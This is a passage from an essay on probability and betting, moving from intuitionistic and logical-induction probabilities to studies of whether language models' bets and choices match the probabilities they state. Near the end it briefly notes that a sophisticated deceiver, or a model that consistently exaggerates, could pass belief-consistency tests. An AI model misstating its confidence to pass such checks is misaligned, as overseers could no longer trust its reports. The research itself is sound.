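Weatherson's *From Classical to Intuitionistic Probability* (2003) bases a theory of probability on tickets like these. In his example, one ticket pays if O. J. Simpson murdered his former wife and the other pays if he did not. A jury acquitted Simpson of the murder in 1995. Each ticket pays $1 plus interest from the day of the bet, so the winner loses nothing by waiting. But it may still make sense to pay less than 50 cents for each ticket, because people may never find out which claim is true. Weatherson takes this point from the philosopher Gilbert Harman, who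 noted that a bet wins when people can establish the claim, which may be long after the event or never.

The logic of such bets resembles intuitionistic logic, which some mathematicians adopted in the early twentieth century because they identified truth with proof. In this logic, establishing "A or B" requires establishing A or establishing B. "A or not-A" is therefore not a logical truth, since people may be unable to establish either. Weatherson's theory gives logical falsehoods a probability of 0 and logical truths a probability of 1, and never gives a claim a higher probability than anything it implies. Its remaining rule is

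$$\Pr(A) + \Pr(B) = \Pr(A \text{ or } B) + \Pr(A \text{ and } B)$$

In ordinary logic, "fire or no fire" has a probability of 1 and "fire and no fire" has a probability of 0, so the probabilities of "fire" and "no fire" must add up to 1. In intuitionistic logic, "fire or no fire" may have a probability of 0.41, in which case the two probabilities add up to 0.41. Weatherson sees keeping the addition rule as an advantage over theories that drop it to allow low degrees of belief in both a claim and its negation.

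Weatherson supports the theory with a Dutch book argument. Someone might value the two tickets at 27p and 14p, but pay £1 for a ticket on "fire or no fire" because it is bound to be true. If tickets pay only on discovery, the £1 ticket pays exactly when one of the other two does. An opponent can sell this person the £1 ticket, buy the other two from them for 41p, and keep 59p whatever the archives contain. Weatherson also proves that no one who follows his rules can be exploited this way. The value of any collection of tickets equals the probability that at least one pays, plus the probability that at least two pay, and so on, so a collection that always pays at least as much as another can't be worth less. The proof assumes that a bettor values a collection at the sum of its parts, which Weatherson himself calls "obviously unrealistic".

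The argument explains the tickets well, but it doesn't show that belief itself follows intuitionistic logic. The prices of 27p and 14p are the probabilities of "fire, with a record" and "no fire, with a record", taken from an ordinary probability table in which fire and no fire add up to 1.

Suppose a historian found a complete set of the church's accounts, which were sure to settle the matter, and announced the find before opening them. If the find was no evidence either way about the fire, the ticket prices would still change to 30p and 70p. Someone who thinks there is no truth beyond what people can establish may want to call the earlier prices degrees of belief, and Weatherson is partly addressing people with such views. For anyone else, the prices measure a mixture of beliefs about the fire and beliefs about the archives. Harman, by contrast, thought that defining logic by such probabilities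 would lead to intuitionistic logic, which he considered a mistake, so he rejected the definition.

### Digits of pi and open conjectures

The ordinary laws of probability are awkward for mathematical claims because they give every logical truth a probability of 1. The trillionth decimal digit of π follows from the definition of π, so a perfectly coherent person must give "it is a 7" a probability of 0 or 1 even before anyone has calculated the digit, whereas most people would say 0.1.

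In *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967), the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a weaker standard for people who can't calculate everything. On his account, a claim is possible for someone unless they know it to be false, and they needn't know everything that follows from what they know. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit may then pay 10p for a £1 ticket on 7. A bookmaker who has calculated it can be sure to win, but the bettor's loss shows ignorance rather than inconsistency, just as it would if the bookmaker already knew the result of a horse race.

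A computer can settle the bet on the trillionth digit. The digit in position 10¹⁰⁰ is just as definite, but no known method could compute it in any useful time, so a bet on it can be settled only in principle.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to all the claims in a formal language and revises them every day as another program proves theorems. The probabilities serve as prices at which imaginary traders, each a reasonably fast computer program, buy and sell tickets worth £1 if a claim is true and nothing if it is false. Until a claim is proved or disproved, the value of its tickets is uncertain, so a trader's wealth is calculated under every assignment of true and false that is consistent with the theorems so far. A trader beats the market if its possible losses stay below some limit while its possible gains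 grow without limit. The algorithm sets prices that no such trader can beat.

Some digits of π are too remote for the algorithm to calculate in time. If the price of "this digit is a 7" stayed at 15p over a series of such digits, and a tenth of them turned out to be sevens, a trader could keep selling tickets and make ever larger profits as the digits came in. The price must therefore approach 10p, provided that no fast program can find a pattern in the digits. This gives a precise sense in which 0.1 is a good probability for a claim that is either certainly true or certainly false. The guarantee covers only the long run, so the prices can be bad for a very long time, and the algorithm is far too slow for practical use.

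The traders also get credit before anything is settled, whereas Weatherson's bettor would have to wait for a proof. A trader who holds tickets on both a claim and its negation immediately counts as owning £1, because one of the two is true in every assignment.

Some conjectures do become possible to settle. VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP problem, had been open since the late 1970s. The conjecture is that the permanent, a quantity calculated from a table of numbers, can't be computed with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only moderately with the size of the table. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of it in November 2026. Both proofs have versions for Lean, a program that checks every step, so two people with a bet on the conjecture now have a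 very good way to settle it.

The deadline in such a bet can affect its value more than the probability that the conjecture is true. In 2025, someone might have been 95% sure that VP ≠ VNP but only 1% sure that anyone would prove it by the end of 2026. A ticket that pays $1 if it is proved by then would have been worth one cent to this person.

The continuum hypothesis, by contrast, can be neither proved nor disproved from the usual axioms of set theory, assuming they are consistent. Kurt Gödel showed that they can't disprove it, and in 1963 Paul Cohen showed that they can't prove it. A ticket that pays on a proof from those axioms is therefore worthless, and so is a ticket on a disproof. A bettor in 1950 couldn't have known this, and could have mistaken the hypothesis for an ordinary hard problem. But whether the hypothesis is independent of the axioms was also an open question, and Cohen's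 proof settled it. In the market of Garrabrant and colleagues, the price of an independent claim ends up strictly between 0 and £1. No theorem shows whether that price was too high or too low, so traders can only test whether it fits the other prices.

### Vague claims

In June 2026, a dispute over the word "permanent" held up the settlement of a Polymarket question about an Iran peace deal, with $345 million at stake. The rules required a "permanent" peace, but the agreement was an interim one (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*). More research wouldn't have resolved the dispute, because both sides could read the agreement and still disagree about whether it was permanent.

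One way to handle such a case is to decide in advance what happens if the claim is neither clearly true nor clearly false. *On Generalizing Kolmogorov* (Dietz, 2010) compares three rules within supervaluationism, a theory of vagueness in which a vague claim is true only if it is true on every acceptable way of making its words precise. Suppose a forecaster assigns probability 0.5 to a clearly permanent peace, 0.2 to a borderline case, and 0.3 to clearly no permanent peace.

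| In a borderline case | Fair price of a £1 ticket | What the price measures |
|---|---|---|
| The bookmaker returns the stake | 0.5/0.8 = 62.5p | Probability of truth, given that the claim is true or false |
| The ticket pays 50p | 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 60p | Expected degree of truth |
| The ticket pays nothing | 50p | Probability of truth |

Dietz prefers the third rule because it is the only one under which a claim never costs more than something it implies. In this theory, "the peace is permanent" implies "the peace is definitely permanent", since the second is true whenever the first is. The second claim is false in borderline cases, so its ticket is worth 50p under all three rules. Under the first two rules, a bettor would pay more for the first claim than for the second. That is a good reason for a logician to choose the third rule, but a researcher who grades a language model might reasonably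 prefer another. The researcher needs to tell the model which rule applies.

Polymarket settles contested claims by vote, so a bettor has to predict how people will vote. This works for almost any contested claim, including a claim that a chatbot believes what it writes. But the score only shows how well the bettor predicted the vote, and the voters may be wrong.

### What would have happened

Nobody can go back to 1420, give the church a stone roof and see whether it burns. Nor can anyone check what the unperformed measurements Pitowsky discusses would have shown, and he doubts that there is a fact to discover. Historians can use statistics on other churches to estimate the effect of a stone roof, but a bet on that estimate is a bet on their method. Computer programs are an unusual exception, because a researcher who has saved all of a program's settings can run it again with one input changed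 and see what it would have done.

Called-off bets can be written on future decisions. One ticket pays if unemployment rises after the central bank cuts interest rates, and the bookmaker returns the stake if there is no cut. Another pays if unemployment rises without a cut, and the bookmaker returns the stake if there is one. A difference between the two prices may not show the effect of cutting rates.

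Suppose the economy is equally likely to be weak or strong. The bank knows which it is, and cuts rates with a probability of 90% if it is weak and 10% if it is strong. The chance that unemployment rises is as follows:

| | Weak economy | Strong economy |
|---|---|---|
| With a cut | 60% | 10% |
| Without a cut | 80% | 20% |

A cut lowers the risk whether the economy is weak or strong. But after a cut, the economy is probably weak, so the fair price of the first ticket is 0.9 × 60p + 0.1 × 10p, or 55p. Without a cut, the economy is probably strong, so the fair price of the second ticket is 0.1 × 80p + 0.9 × 20p, or 26p. Anyone who reads the prices as advice would wrongly conclude that cutting rates causes unemployment.

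If the bank tossed a coin to decide, the prices would be 35p and 50p, and they would correctly favour the cut. So a called-off bet can measure the effect of a decision if the decision is random or otherwise unrelated to anything else that affects the outcome. If not, the bet also measures what people would infer from the decision about the state of the world.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

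Published forecasts can often affect the events they predict, which breaks an assumption behind proper scoring rules. If a widely used chatbot predicts that a bank will probably fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause it to fail.

Suppose that the bank would fail with a probability of 20% if the published forecast were zero, and that every extra 10 percentage points in the forecast add 5 to the real risk. With a forecast of q, the chance of failure is

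$$f(q) = 0.2 + 0.5q$$

A forecast of 40% makes itself accurate, because announcing it produces a 40% risk that the bank fails (f(0.4) = 0.4). But the expected Brier score, f(q)(1 − q)² + (1 − f(q))q², simplifies to 0.2 + 0.1q, which is lowest at q = 0. A forecaster who cares only about the score should therefore announce that the bank can't fail, although the risk would then be 20%. This false forecast has an expected score of 0.20, compared with 0.24 for the accurate one. It scores better because it makes the outcome more predictable, and here it also makes the bank safer. If fear had a stronger effect, predicting failure could give the best score.

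Sometimes more than one forecast makes itself true. If a bank's customers ignore any forecast below 50% but panic at 50% or above, the risk might be 10% when they ignore it and 90% when they panic. Forecasts of 10% and 90% would then both be accurate, and the facts about the bank don't determine which one to publish. A traffic warning can have the opposite problem, where no forecast is accurate once drivers hear it. If drivers avoid a road whenever the forecast chance of a jam is at least 50%, and fill it otherwise, the real chance might be 10% after a high forecast and 90% after a low one.

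Participants in a betting market can also interfere with the outcome. Nel's 300 questions include 19 in a category called "Mentions", which covers bets on which words public figures will use. A speaker who has seen the market can decide such a bet by saying the word.

For research, the simplest remedy is to keep forecasts secret until the event is over. The score then measures how well the forecaster predicts what happens when nobody sees the forecast. That may be the wrong measure for a chatbot, because many users who ask about a bank's prospects will use the forecast to decide whether to leave their money there.

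## Do a model's bets and choices match the probabilities it states?

A researcher can offer a language model a bet on rain and check the transcript to see whether it accepted. There is no such record of whether the model's credence in rain is 0.7, so only the claim about the bet meets Pitowsky's requirement of a workable procedure for settling it. Anyone who attributes a credence to a model therefore has to say which choices would count as evidence for it, and then find out whether the model makes them.

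### What would a model's credence be?

According to Keeling and Street, researchers who write that a model is "70% confident" usually mean it literally, not as shorthand for a number that helps users regardless of what produced it. Many of these researchers want models to be honest and worry that a model could be well calibrated just by imitating a well-calibrated person. That worry makes sense only if the model could have a confidence of its own that differs from the number it writes.

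Philosophers use "credence" in two ways. For mentalists, a credence is a real state inside an agent that, together with its desires, causes its actions. For behaviourists, it is a number that summarises a pattern of choices. Keeling and Street think that researchers mean the mentalist kind. They find it plausible that language models have such states but consider the evidence inconclusive. A model's own reports are weak evidence because it learned to produce them from human writing. Other researchers have trained small programs, called probes, to tell from a model's internal activity whether a sentence is true, and the probes do better than chance. The activity therefore carries information about truth, but that information might not belong to a belief. Keeling and Street point out that a probe would also work if the model had desires that happened to correlate with the truth.

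Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reject bets and scoring rules as measures of a model's beliefs, since nobody can pay a model and it might not value money anyway. They propose examining the model's internal states instead, and set four standards for counting a state as a belief. It should be accurate, coherent and uniform across subjects, and the model should use it in deciding what to write. A state can meet each standard to varying degrees.

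Interpretationists attribute beliefs and desires to a system based on its actions, without requiring payment or an examination of its internals. Under a definition that Smolin and Wilder take from the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if supposing that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. This view is the easiest to test because researchers can record actions, but someone still has to decide which actions to predict and how accurate the predictions must be.

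### Bets in dollars and LLMCoin

Pawitan and Holmes (2025), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, asked three 2024 models for "fair betting odds" on their answers to 187 questions about cause and effect. They told the models that another person could take either side of a one-dollar bet at those odds, a safeguard that comes from de Finetti. All three models were right about 70% of the time, but their odds differed widely. GPT-4o offered 1:1 on 55% of its answers. GPT-4 Turbo offered 1:1 on 22% and lower odds on the rest, while Mistral Large 2 nearly always offered odds higher than 1:1.

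The models seem to have used "odds" in different senses. If someone is 75% sure of an answer, the odds in its favour are 3:1, but a bookmaker might quote the same probability as 1:3, meaning $1 of profit for every $3 staked. GPT-4 Turbo's low odds and Mistral's high odds may therefore both have indicated confidence.

Pawitan and Holmes also tested whether the models kept their answers when asked to reconsider. Mistral rated its confidence at 95 or more out of 100 for 86% of its answers, yet it kept only 13% of its answers when the next prompt was "Please think again carefully". When the request came after the confidence rating and included an explanation that the experimenters always ask for a second check, Mistral kept 98%. Because its persistence depended so much on how it was asked, persistence is very weak evidence of its confidence.

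Stakes are less ambiguous than odds. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, Todasco (2025) had three models forecast whether six other models would correctly answer each of 100 mathematics and logic questions. In one condition, the forecasters only answered yes or no. In the other, they started with 1,000,000 units of an imaginary currency, LLMCoin, and also had to stake between 1 and 100,000 coins on every forecast at even odds. Todasco prompted them to maximise their final balance. Each condition produced 5,400 forecasts.

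Betting didn't clearly improve the forecasts, of which 81.5% were right with stakes and 79.1% without (p = 0.089). But the forecasts with larger stakes were right more often:

| Stake in coins | Bets | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001–40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| 40,000 or more | 170 | 98.8% |

Even-odds stakes don't translate into probabilities, for the reasons given in the discussion of scoring rules, so the table can only show that forecasts with larger stakes were more often correct. Some of that pattern is probably due to timing, because large bets tended to come in later rounds, when the forecasts were better anyway. The models learned the results after each of four rounds of 150 forecasts, and their accuracy rose from 75% in the first round to 87% in the last. Their average balance also rose, from 1 million coins at the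 start to 4.3 million before the last round. The stakes in a round were not supposed to exceed the balance, so the average stake could be at most about 6,700 coins in the first round, but about 28,700 in the last.

Timing can't explain everything, since the largest bets did much better than the last round as a whole. But some small stakes didn't reflect doubt about a particular question. In one run, Qwen 3 Max Thinking staked a single coin on every forecast in the opening round, which accounts for 150 of the 871 smallest bets. Todasco didn't ask the models for probabilities, so the experiment can't show whether their stakes matched the probabilities they would have stated.

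### Bets that contradict the stated probability

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, compared the bets and probabilities of seven models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They took questions about future events from the forecasting site Metaculus and obtained each model's probability, both as a stated number and from its token probabilities. In a separate prompt, they gave the model $100 and the market's probability and asked it to bet in line with its beliefs.

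Suppose a model states 80% and the market is at 60%. A £1 ticket on "yes" then costs 60p and is worth 80p to the model, so it should buy. If the prompt tells it to maximise expected money, it should stake everything. If the prompt tells it to maximise the expected logarithm of its money, the best fraction to stake at market probability m is

$$f = \frac{p-m}{1-m} = \frac{0.8-0.6}{1-0.6} = 0.5$$

or $50. A bet on "no" would be a mistake in both cases.

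The models could do this kind of calculation. In a preliminary test, Pal and colleagues offered bets on a fair coin at market probabilities of 25% and 75% for heads. Every model except Gemma 2 9B bet on the right side each time, and GPT-4o and both Gemini models also bet exactly the right amounts. But on the real questions, no model bet on the side implied by its own probability more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models usually bet on the wrong side.

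Some of the mismatch between bets and token probabilities may come from how the token probabilities are measured. The prompt made the model answer "T" or "F". A forecaster who gives an event a 30% chance will nearly always answer "F", which could leave "T" with a token probability of only 2%. If the market is at 10%, this forecaster should buy "yes", but a researcher who relies on the token probability will count that bet as a contradiction.

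Stated probabilities don't have this problem, but the bets contradicted them too. The model saw the market's probability only in the betting prompt, and could reasonably have treated it as evidence. Moving part of the way towards the market's probability would make the bets smaller without reversing them. For example, someone who starts at 80% and moves part of the way towards a market at 60% still ends up above 60%.

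The side a model took when maximising money had a correlation of about 90% with the side it took when maximising its logarithm, so something steady determined the bets, and the stated probability didn't capture it. Pal and colleagues think two explanations are probably both partly right. Their methods may have missed the confidence the models act on, or the models may have no fixed confidence to act on.

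The experimenters also looked at choices that involve no betting. In one test, the models could use a search tool if they were unsure of the answer to a trivia question. In another, the experimenters told the models that their answer was wrong. The models were generally more likely to search, or to change their answer, when their confidence was low, but the relationship was moderate. Mistral Small's stated confidence had almost no relationship with its decision to search.

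Calibration was only weakly related to consistency, with an average rank correlation of 0.17. Seven models are too few for a precise estimate, but there was little reason to expect a close relationship, because calibration measures how well a model's stated probabilities match outcomes and consistency measures how well they match its choices.

A model whose choices match its stated probabilities can still be badly wrong. In *Confident at the moment of action*, Joshi (2026) had models play a chess variant in which each player can secretly transfer the king's role to another piece, and capturing that piece wins the game. On every turn, the model chose a move and gave probabilities for where the opponent's royal piece was. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured a piece 62 times after giving it more than a 50% chance of being royal. Those captures were consistent with its probabilities, but only one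 of the pieces was royal. The test is somewhat unfair, because a piece that the opponent leaves open to capture is less likely than others to be royal, but a good forecaster would allow for that. The same model also had the worst score in the 15-model test by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, so other models may do much better.

### Answering when mistakes are expensive

A model that can decline to answer makes a kind of bet whenever it answers. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, offered ten models 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining, and a penalty of λ points for a wrong answer. With confidence c, answering is worth c − (1 − c)λ points on average, which is positive only if

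$$c > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

A model should therefore answer when its confidence is above 50% if the penalty is 1 point, above 91% if the penalty is 10 points, and above 99% if the penalty is 100 points.

The models hardly ever abstained, even at the highest penalties. The table gives results for five of them on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. Wang and colleagues scaled the scores to make them comparable across penalties. The last column shows what the models would have scored if a simple program had applied the rule to their stated confidence.

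| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that fit it | Actual score | Score with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | −0.69 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 76% | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| Qwen3-Next, reasoning | 94% | 49% | −0.79 | −0.37 |

The models that look most consistent here are mostly the most overconfident ones. A model that always claimed 100% and always answered would be perfectly consistent but would lose a great many points. The stated probabilities were still useful, because following them would have avoided most of the losses. Explicitly telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

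Other work finds a closer connection between confidence and the decision to answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) argues that a model's reported confidence is more closely related to whether it commits to an answer than to whether the answer is right. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) argues that confidence influences behavior, using models that rated their earlier answers on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These findings are compatible with those of Wang and colleagues, because a model could abstain on the questions it is least sure of and still ignore the size of the penalty.

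A model might also keep answering because it prefers to answer. Suppose it states 70% and answers at a penalty of 10 points, where answering has an expected score of 0.7 − 0.3 × 10, or −2.3. If the model valued the act of answering at 2.3 points or more, its choice would fit its stated confidence. At a penalty of 100, it would have to value answering at 29.3 points or more, and it is simpler to suppose that it ignores the points. But we can't tell from the choice alone whether the belief or the preference is unusual. Ramsey faced this difficulty with people, and *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) raises it for language models.

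### Testing a stated belief without knowing the preferences

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents two tests that work whatever a model's preferences are. In the experiments, a model reads a patient's details and states the probability p that the patient has a certain disease. In a separate conversation, it reads the same details and chooses between diagnosing the disease, ruling it out and deferring the decision. The researchers know whether the patient had the disease.

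The tests ask whether a nearly rational agent that really had credence p could have made these choices. "Nearly rational" covers a lot. The agent takes each action a with some probability q_a, and sets these probabilities to make the following quantity as large as possible:

$$\sum_a q_a\,\bigl[p\,u(a,\text{ill}) + (1-p)\,u(a,\text{healthy})\bigr] - C(q)$$

The value u of each action can be anything, as long as it depends only on the action and on whether the patient is ill. The term C allows for imperfect choices, such as those caused by random errors or by a tendency to stick to habits learned in training.

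The patient's details appear in this formula only through p. If the agent gives two patients the same probability, it must make the same choice for both, apart from random variation unrelated to their health. So once we know p, also knowing the agent's choice doesn't help us predict who is ill.

Suppose a model states a 30% probability of disease for each of 100 patients, and 30 of them are ill. It diagnoses the disease in 40 patients and rules it out in the other 60. If the 30% reflected all the model's information about their health, about 12 of the 40 and 18 of the 60 should be ill. If the numbers are instead 20 and 10, half of the patients it diagnosed are ill, but only a sixth of the others. The model gave all the patients the same probability but still distinguished between them when it acted. Yamin and colleagues write that such an agent must "know more than they say". The test is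 whether illness is about equally common in both groups, so a model can pass even if its stated probability is inaccurate. If only 10 of the 100 patients were ill, the model would pass as long as about 4 of them were among the 40.

The other test checks that choices shift in the right order as the probability rises. With only two actions, the share of patients that the model diagnoses must either never fall or never rise as p goes up. With three, the share it defers can sensibly rise and then fall. So let d_a be how much more action a is worth when the patient is ill than when the patient is healthy. Take two probabilities, p and a higher one p′, at which the agent chooses with probabilities q and q′. At p it does at least as well with q as it would with q′, and at p′ the reverse is true. Adding these two inequalities cancels the unknown term C and leaves

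$$\sum_a q'_a\,d_a \;\ge\; \sum_a q_a\,d_a$$

As the stated probability rises, the model must on average move towards actions that are worth more if the patient is ill. In an invented example, d is 0 for ruling out the disease, 0.5 for deferring and 1 for diagnosing.

| Stated probability | Rules out | Defers | Diagnoses | Average d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 15% | 5% | 0.125 |
| 40% | 30% | 40% | 30% | 0.50 |
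| 80% | 5% | 20% | 75% | 0.85 |

Researchers don't know a model's real values of d, so they search by computer for any values that make the average rise at every step. If no such values exist, no preferences could explain the choices. This would happen if the model chose the same way at 10% and 80% but differently at 40%.

A model needs to pass both tests. A model that chose at random and stated random numbers would pass the first, since its choices would contain no information about anyone's health. Yamin and colleagues prove that, apart from a technical exception, a model meets both conditions if and only if some nearly rational agent with credence p would behave as the model does.

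They applied the tests to GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. Each model judged patients in four tasks, involving heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the test of whether the stated probability contained all the information in the choices. Recalibrating the probabilities didn't help, because it can't distinguish between patients to whom the model gave the same probability.

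Most of the failures were small. Yamin and colleagues measured them by predicting who was ill, first from the stated probability alone and then with the model's choice added. Adding the choice reduced the squared error by about 5% on average for DeepSeek R1 and for GPT-5 with high reasoning, compared with 15% for Llama. The improvement was clearly above zero in only eight of the 16 combinations. The models did better on the order of their choices, which was strictly right in nine combinations, compatible with a weaker version of the rule in six, and wrong only for Llama on fever.

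Some of the missing information may be due to chance variation in what a model states. Suppose a model writes 25% in one conversation and 35% in the next about the same patient, and acts on a new estimate each time. Its choice then reflects a second estimate from the patient's details, which can help predict the illness even if every number the model wrote was sincere. Yamin and colleagues also told the models that their probabilities would be scored by squared error. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, this changed the numbers about as much as asking again did.

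The authors compare passing their tests to a failed attempt at refutation, which doesn't prove that the model has the belief. They mention that a sophisticated deceiver could pass. A model that exaggerated consistently could also pass, for example by writing 90% whenever it acted on 60% and 95% whenever it acted on 70%. Its stated probabilities would still be in the right order and contain all the information in its choices. A model that ruled out the disease more often as the probability of disease rose would also pass the test of order, because the method allows perverse preferences. To find out whether a model that writes 90% is acting on 90%, we have to assume something about what it is trying to achieve.

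### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder treat every answer as an imperfect measurement of a hidden number, z, the model's degree of belief about a particular case. If this number exists, a researcher should be able to estimate it from some of the model's answers and use the estimate to predict the others.

They used 500 cases in each of three domains. The models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in a game of Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result. For each case, nine models answered 16 prompts. Three asked for a probability or a verbal rating, one asked for a plain decision, and twelve gave the model a rule for deciding. Those twelve consisted of four levels of risk, each described in three equivalent ways:

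| Screen the patient if the probability is at least | A missed case costs, relative to a false alarm | A bet that loses 1 point if wrong gains, if right |
|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 2 times as much | 2 points |
| 20% | 4 times as much | 4 points |
| 10% | 9 times as much | 9 points |
| 5% | 19 times as much | 19 points |

Their statistical model is deliberately simple. The stated probability varies around z, and the chance of a "yes" to each decision rises with z around a threshold t:

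$$\ln\frac{\Pr(\text{yes})}{\Pr(\text{no})} = \beta\left[\ln\frac{z}{1-z} - \ln\frac{t}{1-t}\right]$$

A model accepts a bet half the time when z equals the threshold t, and a larger β makes the acceptance rate change more sharply around t. For example, with t = 0.45 and β = 4, the model would accept about 92% of the time at z = 0.6 and 7% of the time at z = 0.3.

Smolin and Wilder estimated the thresholds from one set of cases. For new cases, they estimated z from the probability answers alone to predict the decisions, and then did the reverse. For the strongest models, the predictions put between 80% and 95% of pairs of cases in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable. Allowing two hidden numbers per case instead of one hardly improved the predictions.

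A researcher can estimate z without using all 16 prompts. For the best models, a single stated probability captured over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. In these settings, a strong model's stated probability is therefore a good guide to what it will choose elsewhere.

This result alone doesn't show that the models responded to the stakes, because Smolin and Wilder estimated a separate threshold for each prompt. A model that ignored the payoffs and always accepted bets on the riskiest-looking tenth of patients would also be very predictable. In a stricter test, the researchers set the thresholds from the instructions, fitted the rest of the formula to two of the three kinds of description, and predicted the models' choices for the third. The predictions remained accurate for the strongest models, even when the researchers also switched to a new domain, but became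 much less accurate for weaker models.

Ideally, a model would switch from declining to accepting the 2-point bet when z passed 33.3%. Weaker models' estimated thresholds were often higher than this when the prompt described a bet, but GPT-5.6 Terra's were close to the instructed thresholds in all three descriptions. A model that states 60% and refuses a bet at 2:1 may therefore have a steady belief and an aversion to bets, or it may be bad at turning its belief into a betting decision. Smolin and Wilder suggest that weaker models have degrees of belief that aren't held directly as probabilities.

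These results are much more favourable than those of Pal and colleagues or Wang and colleagues. Newer models are part of the reason, since the trend with capability is strong. The tasks also differ. Smolin and Wilder told the model in every prompt to reason first, so it could write down a probability and then compare it with the threshold. Their models also chose between two ordinary answers about someone else's health or role, while Wang and colleagues' models had to give up answering, which their training may have discouraged. Neither experiment shows how a model will behave in long tasks where nobody mentions probabilities or payoffs.

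### Does the belief belong to the model or to the conversation?

If a model reasons before it answers, the probability it states depends on what it happens to write in its reasoning. In Smolin and Wilder's experiments, differences in the reasoning accounted for about half the variation in the probabilities stated for the same case.

The choices depended on the reasoning as well. In a further experiment, Smolin and Wilder gave all 16 prompts after each piece of reasoning. They could usually predict a model's choices better from probabilities it had stated after the same reasoning than from those it had stated after different reasoning about the same case, though these were generally useful too. "The model is 70% sure" could therefore mean that it is 70% sure after the reasoning in this conversation, or that its probabilities average 70% over many conversations. The first meaning is the one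 to use for predicting the next choice in a conversation, while the second matters more to a developer deciding whether to release the model.

### Fixing the preferences and the correct probability

When a model makes a bad decision, it may have misjudged the probability or misused it. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, separated these errors by inventing problems in which the penalties and the correct probability are known. A prompt lists past cases with up to five yes-or-no features and their outcomes, and the chance of a positive outcome depends only on how many features are present. The model states a probability for a new case and, in separate prompts, makes decisions about that case under nine different penalty rules.

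Suppose that the correct probability of an illness is 30%, that treating a healthy patient costs 1 unit, and that failing to treat a sick one costs 4. Treatment has an expected cost of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, and no treatment has an expected cost of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. It is best to treat anyone whose probability is above 20%, and a wrong decision in this case costs an extra 0.5. Sun and colleagues split this extra cost into a part due to the stated belief and a remainder:

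| Stated probability | Decision | Cost of acting on the stated belief | Remainder | Total extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Don't treat | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 30% | Don't treat | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 15% | Treat | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

In the last row, the model makes a better decision than its stated probability implies, which suggests that it acted on some other estimate. An evaluator would expect a bad decision from the probability alone, and would see nothing wrong if they checked only the decision.

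With one feature or none, several leading models made no errors of either kind, including GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with high reasoning. With five features, these models did worse, mainly because their probabilities were inaccurate. GPT-5.5 with reasoning switched off, however, often made decisions that did not fit its stated probabilities, even in the easiest problems.

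To find out why GPT-5.5's decisions sometimes disagreed with its stated probabilities in the main experiment, Sun and colleagues gave it the probability and asked only for the decision. With medium reasoning, it reliably chose correctly, so in the main experiment it had probably used different estimates for the two. Without reasoning, it chose the action implied by the given probability only 87% to 90% of the time, so it also had trouble applying the costs.

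The "correct" probabilities in these problems also assume that only the number of features matters. The prompts don't mention this, and a model could reasonably suppose that particular features are important. When Sun and colleagues recalculated the correct probabilities on that basis, the models' errors shrank. They also found that training models to state more accurate probabilities didn't necessarily improve their decisions.

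### Which claims about a model's beliefs can be settled?

Two people who want to bet on what a model believes need to agree on a record beforehand. For many claims, they can:

| Claim | Record that would settle it |
|---|---|
| The model will accept this bet | Its reply |
| It accepts 2:1 bets when it states more than 33.3%, and declines them otherwise | Its stated probabilities and its replies on new cases |
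| Its stated probability leaves out something it knows about the patients | Its choices, together with the patients' test results |
| After this reasoning, its degree of belief is about 0.7 | Its choices in many copies of the conversation |
| It has a credence in the sense in which people have them | None that both sides would accept |

The bettors would have to specify the model version, prompt wording, temperature and number of trials, since each can change the result. They would also need a cut-off, such as "at least 90% of 500 replies". Without these details, two people could read the same transcripts and disagree about who had won, as the bettors on a "permanent" peace did.

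Claims about a single conversation are easier to test with a model than with a person. A researcher can save the conversation and continue a thousand copies of it, offering a different bet in each. In Pitowsky's quantum gambles, by contrast, performing one measurement rules out others on the same particle. Offering a bet may still affect the model's reply, as Ramsey feared.

The odds at which a model switches from accepting a bet to declining it don't by themselves establish its degree of belief. A model that switches when the break-even probability reaches 70% might have a credence of 0.7, or a credence of 0.8 and some aversion to bets. Ramsey's method can help distinguish these by measuring how the model values points. Comparing the probability, cost and bet versions of the same decision provides another check, because an aversion to betting shouldn't affect a decision that the prompt doesn't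 call a bet.

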